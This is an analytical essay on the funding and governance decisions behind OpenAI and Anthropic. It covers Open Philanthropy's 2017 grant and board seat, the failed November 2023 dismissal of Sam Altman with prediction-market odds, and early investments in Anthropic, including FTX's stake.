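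The commenter, supposedly Moskovitz, objected that OpenAI did not need one big success or a billion dollars to survive. When its cash was about to run out, it needed to persuade somebody to invest another $30 million at any valuation. The commenter had watched Vicarious raise several rounds because investors liked its story and its smaller results. This is a good objection to treating success as all or nothing, since a lab that draws no winning ball may still learn something it can sell. The model's odds of 1 per cent are also arbitrary. But money still matters even if the lab only has to reach its next funding round, because with less cash it would have had to run fewer experiments or accept a worse deal.

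The same commenter's argument that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on up to $1 billion from its original backers, including Musk, is unconvincing because Musk withheld his money in late 2017 while the founders argued about who would control a for-profit company. The Mendocino Voice reports Altman's testimony that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, twice as much as Open Philanthropy, and that the cut left OpenAI with an extremely short runway. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) reports that the lab hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. Altman had an interest in making the shortage sound severe, because it helped him justify the for-profit company, but the tax filings match his figure for 2018.

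According to the filings, OpenAI had net assets of only $2.2 million at the end of 2018, enough for about 15 days at that year's rate of spending. Without Open Philanthropy's first two payments or money to replace them, the lab would have owed about $18 million more than it owned if it had spent the same amount.

Other donors came forward when OpenAI needed them. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs after Musk stopped paying. When Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI announced that Hoffman was increasing his contribution and named several new donors, including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind. These donors might have given more if Open Philanthropy had given nothing. But they were already being asked to fill the gap Musk had left, and OpenAI still missed its target by half.

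The whole grant would have paid for about seven months of OpenAI's work at its 2018 rate of spending. Seven months is a sensible upper guess for how far the money itself advanced the lab. The effect on AI as a whole must have been smaller, because most of the field was elsewhere. Refusing the grant would more likely have led to some mixture of slower hiring, larger gifts from others and an earlier turn to investors than to a seven-month delay. It might even have made the race worse if OpenAI had become commercial a few months sooner as a result. This estimate leaves out the effect of Open Philanthropy's endorsement, which could have brought people to OpenAI even if the lab had little need for the money.

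In March 2017 the grantmakers could have known that OpenAI had received only a small part of the pledge, but not that Musk would stop paying within the year. If they thought its backers would soon give the rest, they had a reasonable excuse for not worrying about speed, and writing this down would have strengthened their case.

### Secret benefits and a missing review

The hardest defence for outsiders to assess is that the board seat produced confidential benefits. One participant in the discussion of the seat recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the grant still did not look like a bad decision and had led to positive changes, which a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. The commenter who seems to be Moskovitz was unsure what anyone could legally share, and said only that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's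 other leaders to spend time on them.

Directors normally keep board business private, so the lack of detail is not suspicious in itself. The public would know about as little whether Karnofsky had achieved a great deal or almost nothing. The public argument may even be unfair to the defenders, since one critic of working with the labs conceded that most people who disagreed were bound by confidentiality. But secrecy can hide failures and harms as easily as benefits, and a second-hand hint of unspecified good results is weak evidence.

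Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the in-depth review that it planned for the end of the three years. Somebody who searched its website found no review and asked about it in public, but received only one answer, a guess about why the partnership had lapsed. Open Philanthropy may have done the review and kept it private, since it had promised to carry one out but not to publish it. It made no second grant, but this is weak evidence of what it thought of the first. OpenAI's for-profit company could raise money from investors after 2019, so further grants would have been poor value even if the first had gone well.

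Some illustrative numbers show how little an outsider can learn from all this. Take a judge who thinks it equally likely that the seat did a lot of good or hardly any. Insiders might hint at secret benefits with probability 0.7 in the good case and 0.5 in the other, because people usually find something to say for their own work. Open Philanthropy might leave its review unpublished with probability 0.6 in the good case and 0.8 in the other. If these two signs are otherwise unrelated, the chance that the seat did a lot of good becomes

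(0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.42 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 51 per cent.

The hints and the missing review almost cancel out. Giving more weight to either would change the conclusion, but probably not by much.

Open Philanthropy could have made the question easier to answer by publishing its own verdict on the three questions. It could have done this without revealing what anyone had said in a board meeting. A grantmaker that asks for trust because its full reasoning is too difficult to communicate has a stronger duty to report how the decision turned out, even if the decision was sound.

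### Karnofsky's later verdict

Karnofsky has publicly defended the grant. He was still co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he discussed it in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as one of the billionaires trying to do as much good as possible, so the conversation probably took place before FTX collapsed in November 2022. If so, he was judging OpenAI before ChatGPT was released and before the AI race became obvious to everyone.

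In the interview he addressed the harm that the 2017 summary had left out. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He also treated the merits of the grant as a separate question, as Shlegeris later did, because much of its purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

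His overall rating of the grant is unclear. In the published transcript, he says he does not look back on it as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". The sentence makes more sense without the first "not", so the transcriber may have misheard a claim that it was one of the better grants. He defends the grant in the rest of his answer and does not call it a mistake.

Karnofsky had an obvious interest in judging his own decision kindly. He also knew more than any of his critics about what happened in the boardroom, and he said in 2022 that he had not signed an agreement forbidding him to criticise OpenAI. He considered a grant responsible if the grantmaker had done enough research to see the foreseeable dangers, and he accepted that some grants would still do unintended harm. The test is fair, but the missing estimate of speed-up counts against him under it.

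Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is now called Coefficient Giving (GiveWell 2017, updated December 2025). It does not appear to have issued a newer verdict on the grant under either name. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic and, whatever he now thinks of the seat at OpenAI, still believes in working on safety from inside a leading lab. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he argued that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for rivals to copy, trying out policies that regulators could later require, and finding out what advanced AI can do.

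## The failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, and by the following Wednesday it had agreed to take him back. Critics of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant often treat this failure as proof that the board seat that came with it was worthless. How much the failure proves depends on how easily the dismissal could have lasted, and on whether a lasting dismissal would have made AI safer.

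### Five days

Six people sat on the board. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had worked for Open Philanthropy. Toner joined in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left, and people often treat her as his successor. He may have recommended her, but that is a guess.

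Sutskever and the three outside directors voted for the dismissal. If an ally of Altman had held Toner's seat, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have kept his job. The 2017 grant may therefore have helped make the dismissal possible, if it contributed to Toner's appointment.

In a sworn deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Removal became feasible only when several directors left in quick succession and Altman's friends no longer had a clear majority. Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. McCauley described similar concerns in testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026): resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior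 leaders.

The public heard almost none of this. The board announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and a leaked memo denied that the company's safety practices were the reason. *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go* (Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy) reported that by Saturday he was discussing a return while investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that Murati, now interim chief executive, was planning to rehire him. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Shear.

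A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman, according to Fortune (2023). More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to join them, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The employees wanted the board to resign. Sutskever signed too, three days after telling Altman he was fired.

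CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023) reports that, under the settlement, Altman would return with a new initial board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The safety community lost most of its influence on the board when Toner and McCauley left.

### The argument from market prices

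Stephen Fowler cited the board's failure to remove Altman as a sign that Open Philanthropy's grant had little effect. Buck Shlegeris replied that after the dismissal, prediction markets had shown a plausible chance that Altman would stay out. If he had, Fowler would hardly have called the grant's effect underwhelming. The failure therefore couldn't show that the grant was obviously bad when Open Philanthropy made it.

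The best surviving prices come from Polymarket, where people bet on whether Altman would be chief executive again by 31 December. A price of 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if he returns would imply a probability of about 10 per cent.

| Time in the United States | Situation | Implied chance of a return |
|---|---|---|
| Night of Sunday 19 November | The board had chosen Shear | 10% |
| Around midday on Monday | Microsoft had hired Altman, and the staff letter was public | 18%, the day's low |
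| Monday afternoon | Pressure on the board was growing | 48–53% |
| Early Tuesday | News had come out of talks to reunite the company | 55% |
| Early Wednesday | OpenAI had announced the agreement | About 98% |

CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) gives the Sunday price, and CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) gives the next three. The last price is inferred from the profit of a trader who had paid 65 cents on average and was up 50 per cent.

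Shlegeris was right about the markets. On Sunday night, traders gave a 90 per cent chance that Altman would still be out at the end of the year. But the market was small, with 225 traders and a total volume of $367,000, according to Struct, a site that tracks such trades. One person had staked about $30,000.

Fowler moved slightly towards Shlegeris's view but still pointed to Open Philanthropy's inside knowledge of OpenAI. The grantmakers might have learned something about Altman's character by 2017 through their close ties to OpenAI, but they couldn't have learned that Microsoft would be ready to hire the entire staff six years later.

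The contract also covered only whether Altman would return, not whether the board would succeed. It paid people who bet against his return the same amount whether OpenAI carried on under Shear or collapsed as its staff moved to Microsoft. If traders on Sunday night had thought these two outcomes equally likely, they would have given the board a 45 per cent chance, not 90, of keeping Altman out and the company intact.

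A low market price on Altman's return does not show that his return was a matter of luck. The outcome may already have been settled while traders were still learning how determined the staff were. The prices are good evidence against the claim that anyone could have foreseen his return, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it was inevitable.

### Near misses that protect a theory

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing experts' political forecasts, studied who accepts the excuse that something nearly happened. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he asked specialists how easily history could have gone differently, including whether the Soviet Union would have become milder decades earlier if the Communist Party had removed Stalin. Experts tended to reject possibilities that threatened a favourite theory. For instance, those who thought Soviet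 communism was repressive by nature doubted that a change of leader would have altered much.

Tetlock then went back to experts whose earlier forecasts he could check. In 1988 he had asked specialists whether the Communist Party would still control the Soviet Union five years later. After the party lost power, those who had expected it to survive were especially likely to believe that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost worked. They argued that it might have succeeded if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk. Experts whose forecasts had come true were less inclined to believe that events had nearly gone the other way. Both tendencies were strongest among people who liked simple explanations and firm conclusions.

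Experts in this line of research had many failed forecasts to excuse. When they were at least 80 per cent confident, they were right only 45 per cent of the time. They usually chose among three possible futures, so random guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

The excuse that a failed prediction was almost right can be true. Some of Tetlock's experts had predicted that Canada would break up, and in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected separation by 50.6 per cent to 49.4. If about six voters in a thousand had switched sides, the separatists would have won. There is no comparable way to measure how close OpenAI's board came to winning.

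People who defend the grant have a reason to think the dismissal nearly succeeded, because that would support their theory that a board seat buys influence. Critics who believe that profit always defeats good intentions have a reason to deny that it was close. Fortune's *Sam Altman* page lists a commentary by Ann Skeet from 27 November 2023 whose headline described the battle between AI profits and ethics as "no contest", although the betting a week earlier had favoured the opposite outcome by nine to one.

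Each side can test itself for hindsight bias by imagining that Altman had not returned. A critic might then have said that the board got lucky, since most of the staff had threatened to leave, while a defender might have ignored luck and called the result proof of Open Philanthropy's foresight. Anyone who thinks the board had a 40 per cent chance of succeeding should use that figure whether or not Altman returned.

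### Was it a close call?

The result was close only if a small, realistic change would probably have reversed it. The best candidate is a better explanation from the board. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about why the directors had acted and called the dismissal "amateur city", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever told the same court that his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and taken poor legal advice. In his deposition, he admitted that he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

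Murati might have made the largest difference. She had supplied the evidence and privately supported the decision, yet she kept in touch with Altman about his return. If she had publicly told the staff what she had told the board, they would have heard a reason for the dismissal from a leader they knew. The result wasn't obvious to the participants either. When Altman asked her during those days whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

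Other forces didn't depend on how anyone behaved that weekend. Employees held shares, and investors were preparing to buy some of them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A collapse would have ruined the sale. Few employees could have ignored that, though Sutskever denied worrying about his own shares. Microsoft had invested $10 billion that year and supplied the computers OpenAI needed. Its offer of jobs also let the staff threaten to resign at little risk to their careers.

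The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees stay. The finance columnist Matt Levine imagined the directors ignoring the investors, who had "no legal recourse" because they had agreed to terms that allowed this. A law firm hired by the new board later found that the old one had acted within its discretion, though it also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

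Some people signed the staff letter for reasons other than loyalty to Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. An employee has much more reason to leave if they expect 90 per cent of their colleagues to go than if they expect 5 per cent, so early impressions may decide whether a company in this position holds together or loses most of its staff. The shares and Microsoft's offer made it easy to threaten a mass departure, and the board's silence helped the threat to spread.

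Altman's return was therefore probably avoidable, at least until Monday. But some of the board's mistakes came from poor preparation rather than bad luck. Sutskever relied heavily on what Murati told him and didn't speak to several people his memo named as witnesses. He said it hadn't occurred to him. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear. Unlike a missed shot in a close basketball game, these are mistakes that a more skilled director would make less often. An estimate of a board seat's value should therefore account for the skill of the person who will hold it.

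### Whether a lasting dismissal would have made AI safer

If Altman had stayed out and OpenAI had survived, Shear or a later chief executive would still have needed Microsoft's money and computers and competed with Google and Anthropic. The directors' main complaint was that Altman's lack of candor made the company hard to supervise, and a more candid leader might have made that easier. Better supervision would have been a real benefit, but it would not by itself have slowed the race between AI companies.

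If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much of the same work without a non-profit board overseeing them. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever disagreed. An organisation founded to benefit humanity might do so by closing, but only if its researchers didn't continue the work elsewhere.

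The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic. According to Sutskever, Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. The journalist Rocket Drew reports that a merger could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. The merger would have left one fewer leading lab, which many people worried about AI risk would have welcomed. It might also have failed to keep OpenAI's staff, who had not chosen to work for Amodei.

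The failed attempt did harm of its own, since the directors used their influence once and lost it. Scott Alexander weighed the consequences two weeks later in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023). He thought there was a very strong case that nothing had changed except that AI companies were now hostile to effective altruists and people worried about safety. He found a weaker case for the more hopeful view that Altman had been about to take control of the board anyway and the compromise had stopped him. If the pessimistic case is right, scoring the board seat as zero because the dismissal failed is too generous.

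### What happened to OpenAI's governance afterwards

In May 2024, shortly after Sutskever left, OpenAI closed the team he had helped to lead, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Campbell's team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, closed later that year. She testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they had replaced.

In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent. By May 2026 the non-profit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said the non-profit had given up significant value without properly assessing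 what it got in return. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether there was any part of its mission that the non-profit couldn't afford, Schizer answered that it could have had more money.

These changes fit the view that commercial pressure was too strong for the board, but they are not independent evidence for it, because they came after Altman's main opponents had left and may partly result from the failed dismissal. OpenAI's earlier history is a fairer test. In 2019, while Karnofsky was a director and nobody was fighting over the chief executive, OpenAI created its for-profit company and took Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. Karnofsky's presence on the board did not prevent OpenAI from becoming dependent on investors, though he may have achieved other things.

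The restructuring also shows that some outside control survived. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had authority over the non-profit because it was a charity, and that authority didn't depend on a board seat or the loyalty of OpenAI's staff.

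## Anthropic: the first investments, 2021 to 2022

Seven people left OpenAI together early in 2021 to found Anthropic. They were led by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees had joined the siblings by June, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Several of them had built GPT-3. Anthropic's backers knew more than DeepMind's first investors could have, because by 2021 DeepMind and OpenAI had each come to depend on a large technology company.

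The published reasons for the split became more pointed over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a March interview, the siblings said they had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with people who already agreed with one another. They did not criticise OpenAI. A year later, people familiar with the matter told Semafor that the founders had thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety. That September, Fortune (2023) reported that Amodei had left to build a more trusted model. The later accounts may be franker, since the founders had reasons to be polite about their old employer in 2022. But by 2023 Anthropic was selling a rival chatbot, and an account of the split that stressed trust helped set it apart.

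### The money and the reasons for it

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the businessman James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Amodei said that the company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term", but also that it meant to build and deploy more capable systems. An investor who read the announcement had no reason to expect that Anthropic would only do research and never sell anything.

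Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round on 29 April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried led the round, and two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, took part, as did Tallinn. FTX invested $500 million, four times the whole first round, and Tallinn has pointed out that it bought non-voting shares. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time and planned to spend the money on the large-scale computing that its experiments needed.

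Tallinn's reasons are the best documented. He contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the split. He told Semafor that he had mixed feelings, because he welcomed a lab focused on safety but also thought "this is proliferation", since one more lab might add to the competition and speed everyone up. He turned down a board seat and argued that Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, should get one. If Tallinn remembers this correctly, he considered the harm that Open Philanthropy had left out of its 2017 summary. He described his doubts two years later, when he was already disappointed. But he has also recalled discussing the investment at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who could presumably confirm it.

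He has since described his general policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Part of the case for this is that AI shares pay most in the worlds where safety work is most needed. Suppose that AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. An ordinary fund turns $1 million into $2 million in either case, while AI shares turn it into $4 million if progress is fast and into nothing if it is slow. The average is the same. But if a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good when progress is fast, the ordinary fund produces

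0.5 × 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 4 units of good,

and the AI shares produce

0.5 × 4 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 6.

The advantage disappears if the investment itself raises the chance of fast progress enough. Tallinn thinks his investment did not, because the founders could easily have found the money elsewhere.

At least one person in the safety community turned down the same opportunity to invest in Anthropic. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, has explained that he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or acquire a financial reason to think well of the company. Tallinn accepts that the worry about signalling was serious. Dai's last reason also applies to later judgments, since anyone who holds the shares has an interest in how people judge the decision to buy them.

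### What people expected before ChatGPT

Public criticism of Anthropic from its first two years is scarce. The clearest example came in August 2021 from Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Wiblin suggested to Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, that a company that builds very large models in order to make them safe might hasten the arrival of larger and more dangerous ones.

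Olah sympathised, but he thought that large models were "basically inevitable" and that they failed in ways smaller ones did not. Some of the largest language models gave false answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. Nobody could study this in small models because they could barely produce coherent text. He estimated that safety researchers who depended on other people's models stayed one to three years behind the leading edge.

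Olah had a separate argument for people who believed large models would be dangerous whatever anyone did. He said they should want a dramatic slowdown, perhaps a moratorium on models above a certain size. He did not expect the world to agree to that without compelling evidence, and he thought only work on large models could supply it.

Olah also suggested how to weigh the safety gained against the speed added. If Anthropic spent 50 per cent of its effort on safety and another lab spent 5 per cent, and if access to large models made safety research 20 times as effective, the combined advantage would be 10 × 20 = 200. He offered such numbers loosely and doubted that anyone could separate safety work from other work so neatly. The factor of 20 is also questionable because it compares a leading lab with outsiders, and Anthropic's founders already had access to large models at OpenAI. One of Olah's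 own examples of research that needed the most advanced models was work he had done there. By leaving, the founders gained control over priorities and closer contact between teams, which he thought could save six months to a year.

Olah also said what would count against the company. He thought it mattered a great deal whether Anthropic trained models slightly smaller than the largest in existence or larger than them, and whether it put on flashy demonstrations that encouraged others to spend more. Amodei set much the same standard in the 2022 interview. He said Anthropic should stay "reasonably close to state of the art" without racing ahead, building far bigger models than its rivals or stirring up excitement about them. Both men spoke before ChatGPT was released, and both were specific enough that later readers can check Anthropic's conduct against what they said.

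Some people heard a firmer promise in private. Moskovitz believed after talking to Amodei that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier, meaning the most capable AI yet built. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen talked to Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and understood that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. One of the company's critics reports that Singh had a similar impression. Another participant in the debate remembered only a plan to think carefully about each release.

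These recollections became public after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, a model that the company said pushed the frontier. Several people with the same impression are better evidence than one, but their accounts cannot show whether Amodei made a promise, described an intention or spoke vaguely to people who hoped for a promise. An investor who relied on an unwritten policy was also taking a visible risk, because by 2021 OpenAI had already abandoned much of the openness it had publicly announced.

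### Four ways to score one decision

Tallinn's 2021 investment did extremely well financially. Anthropic's valuation rose about 1,600-fold, from $623 million in his round to more than $1 trillion at its stock market listing in November 2026. Later share issues will have reduced the first investors' portion, but someone whose portion fell by three-quarters would still have made 400 times the original stake. Most of the gain came after September 2023, when the company was worth around $4 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Someone judging the investment then would have seen a roughly sixfold gain. The return has some bearing on safety if the investors spend it as Tallinn intends, but the value of that spending is also not yet known.

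The safety research is harder to judge. By the second round, Anthropic had worked out in detail how some small language models function and had released data to help other labs train models closer to what people want. Richard Ngo, in *What just happened?*, calls some of the early work on the inner workings of models scientifically valuable, but he thinks much of what the company called alignment research also made AI more capable. Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant that was meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. In Ngo's view, the researchers had to invent the assistant to have something to align, and it became the forerunner of Claude. If he is right, the paper should count both for and against the investments. Olah's team had also worked at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, so only research it would not have done there counts as a benefit of the new company.

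Judgments of Anthropic's influence on its rivals' conduct depend heavily on when they are made. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published policies of their own. This looked like the good example that Amodei had hoped to set, although the British government was also asking leading companies to describe such policies ahead of its AI summit that autumn. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with goals that it would publish and grade itself against. Someone who had given Anthropic's backers credit for the first policy would have to withdraw some of that credit. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios. Their support would be much stronger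 evidence of influence if any of the three companies had slowed down as a result.

The effect on speed looks worst for the investors, though nobody knows how large it was. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research until March 2023. Tallinn and Ngo both credit the company for this restraint, which may have delayed the chatbot boom by several months. But this is a benefit only compared with a more reckless Anthropic, because without the company there would have been no Claude to hold back.

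The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to release ChatGPT quickly. If the report is correct, Anthropic sped up the race by being a credible rival, before it had released anything. Since Claude 3 Opus, its new models have regularly advanced the frontier, so the company fails the test that Olah and Amodei described.

### Verdicts and the events before them

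The table lists some dated verdicts and what had happened shortly before each one. The 2025 entry comes from Wiblin's summary of his interview with Holden Karnofsky, and the early 2026 entry comes from *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewritten policy.

| Date | What had happened shortly before | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Anthropic had raised its first round | Olah: the added speed would be small beside the gain in safety |
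| April 2023 | Claude had appeared, and Anthropic had not signed the letter calling for a six-month pause | Tallinn: the most careful lab, but perhaps nobody should be doing this work |
| July 2025 | Karnofsky had joined the company | Karnofsky: Anthropic is managing to race and put safety first |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause | *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "The experiment is over" |
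| November 2026 | Anthropic had sold shares to the public | Legal experts interviewed by NPR: pressure from shareholders could cloud safety decisions |

The verdicts become more negative, except for the one given by an employee, but they are not all about the same thing. The promise to pause did not exist when Tallinn and Moskovitz invested, so its removal cannot show that they misread a document. The removal is relevant to whether a company under commercial pressure keeps voluntary promises, which investors in 2021 needed to judge. The stock offering is even weaker evidence about the decisions made in 2021, because a listing, like DeepMind's sale to Google, was a foreseeable result of success.

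Tallinn's view of the investment has moved in both directions. In April 2023 he told Semafor that he wasn't sure Anthropic should be working on such dangerous systems. In a later online discussion he tried to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest, and said he did not see it being obviously better, though the difference might still become clear. His original decision was the same both times, but in 2023 he was judging a strategy of buying influence, and Anthropic had just declined to sign a letter organised by an institute he had co-founded. In the later comment he was comparing the world with his investment to one without it.

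One employee who joined in 2021 guarded against this kind of drift by writing down events that would be grounds for resigning, partly before starting and partly as new policies appeared. The list includes a severe or wilful violation of the safety policy, and the abolition without a good replacement of the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. After Anthropic rewrote the safety policy in 2026, someone asked whether the rewrite counted as a violation, since the company had followed its own procedure for changing the policy. A written standard helps only if it also covers changes the company makes to the standard itself.

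### FTX's stake

FTX's investment is the clearest case of a bad decision with a good financial outcome. When the exchange collapsed in November 2022, investigators found that Bankman-Fried had been spending customers' deposits. The $500 million of Anthropic shares appeared on the balance sheet he drew up while looking for a rescuer.

In March 2024 FTX's bankruptcy administrators agreed to sell about two-thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million. They sold the rest within a few months for about $452 million. The total, roughly $1.34 billion, was 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and it helped repay creditors. But it was less than a tenth of the $14.5 billion or more that the administrators expected to pay out, so the popular story that Anthropic rescued FTX's customers is exaggerated.

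None of this makes the original decision better. The customers had not agreed to the bet, and they would have borne the loss if Anthropic had failed, with no right to the whole gain if it succeeded. When Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison that same March, he said that a thief who gambles successfully with stolen money in Las Vegas does not earn a shorter sentence by paying it back out of the winnings.

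Anthropic's decision to accept FTX's money in April 2022 should be judged separately from FTX's decision to invest. At the time, FTX had respected investors and few people suspected fraud, and Anthropic limited the risk by giving FTX no voting rights. Based on public information, the choice was reasonable, though an investor who acts like a donor and offers four times the previous round deserves some extra checking.

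The administrators were right to sell their stake of about 8 per cent in Anthropic, by any standard that does not require them to have foreseen a trillion-dollar company. Their job was to return money to people who had already waited more than a year for it, and holding on would have meant gambling with the customers' money again. The sale has looked worse every year since. If later share issues had halved the stake, it would have been worth about $40 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, thirty times what they received.

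### Would another company have taken Anthropic's place?

Defenders of the first investors argue that if they had not invested, a less careful company would have been in the same position. The evidence is better for the argument's claim about money than for its claim about companies.

Tallinn says the founders would certainly have raised an equivalent sum without him, perhaps at a better price, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start. In his account, the founders did not want such investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He allows that backers who cared about safety may have helped with recruiting. He had an interest in believing that the money would have come anyway, but later events make it plausible, since Google, Salesforce and Amazon were soon investing on a much larger scale. If it is true, the first investors deserve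 little blame or credit for Anthropic's existence, beyond credit for whatever independence their money bought in the first year or two.

The claim about companies matters more because it applies to the founders and everyone who went to work for them. Karnofsky denies that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where all the players would prefer to hold back but each feels forced to compete. He argues that many of them don't want to slow down, so if cautious people withdrew, the others would continue at almost the same speed.

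Critics reply that Anthropic did not replace any other lab. OpenAI and Google carried on, and the field gained a strong competitor led by people who had done much to start the race. Ngo complains that Amodei is now racing at Anthropic to solve a problem he helped create at OpenAI, which Ngo sees as part of a pattern across all three labs. Others stress that Anthropic repeated the history of DeepMind and then OpenAI, whose founders had also promised caution, attracted worried engineers and donors, and turned to a large company for money and computing power. Anthropic's backers relied on some of the same safeguards as OpenAI's, including a trusted person on the board. In Anthropic's case this was Muehlhauser, who later left.

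A little algebra shows what the two sides need to establish. Let *r* be the probability that another company would have filled Anthropic's place, *B* the benefit of having a more careful company there, and *H* the harm of an extra competitor if the place would otherwise have stayed empty. Leaving research aside, founding Anthropic helped if

*rB* > (1 − *r*)*H*, or equivalently *r* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*).

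If an extra competitor does three times as much harm as a careful replacement does good, the defenders' argument works only if *r* is above 75 per cent. If Anthropic becomes more like its rivals, *B* shrinks and the required probability rises. Changes to its safety policy therefore matter to this argument even though they came years after the investment.

Several kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement. Offers from other investors in early 2021 would test Tallinn's claim about money. The founders' fallback plans would show whether they would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI, where their work might have sped up a single competitor, or scattered to universities and other firms. Rivals' internal messages could show whether they released ChatGPT and other models earlier because they feared Anthropic, and whether Anthropic's safety policy persuaded anyone who was not already responding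 to a government. The strongest evidence of greater care would be a sacrifice that Anthropic kept up after its rivals declined to follow. Holding back Claude was a sacrifice of this kind, but it lasted less than a year. Lawsuits have exposed many of the founders' emails at OpenAI, but no comparable collection from Anthropic's founding appears to be public.

A verdict on catastrophic risk would be premature even with all these records, because nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The final result may not settle much either. Suppose that a judge thinks it equally likely that backing Anthropic lowered the probability of catastrophe from 20 to 18 per cent or raised it to 22. If no catastrophe happens, the judge's confidence that the backing helped should become

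0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.78) ≈ 51 per cent.

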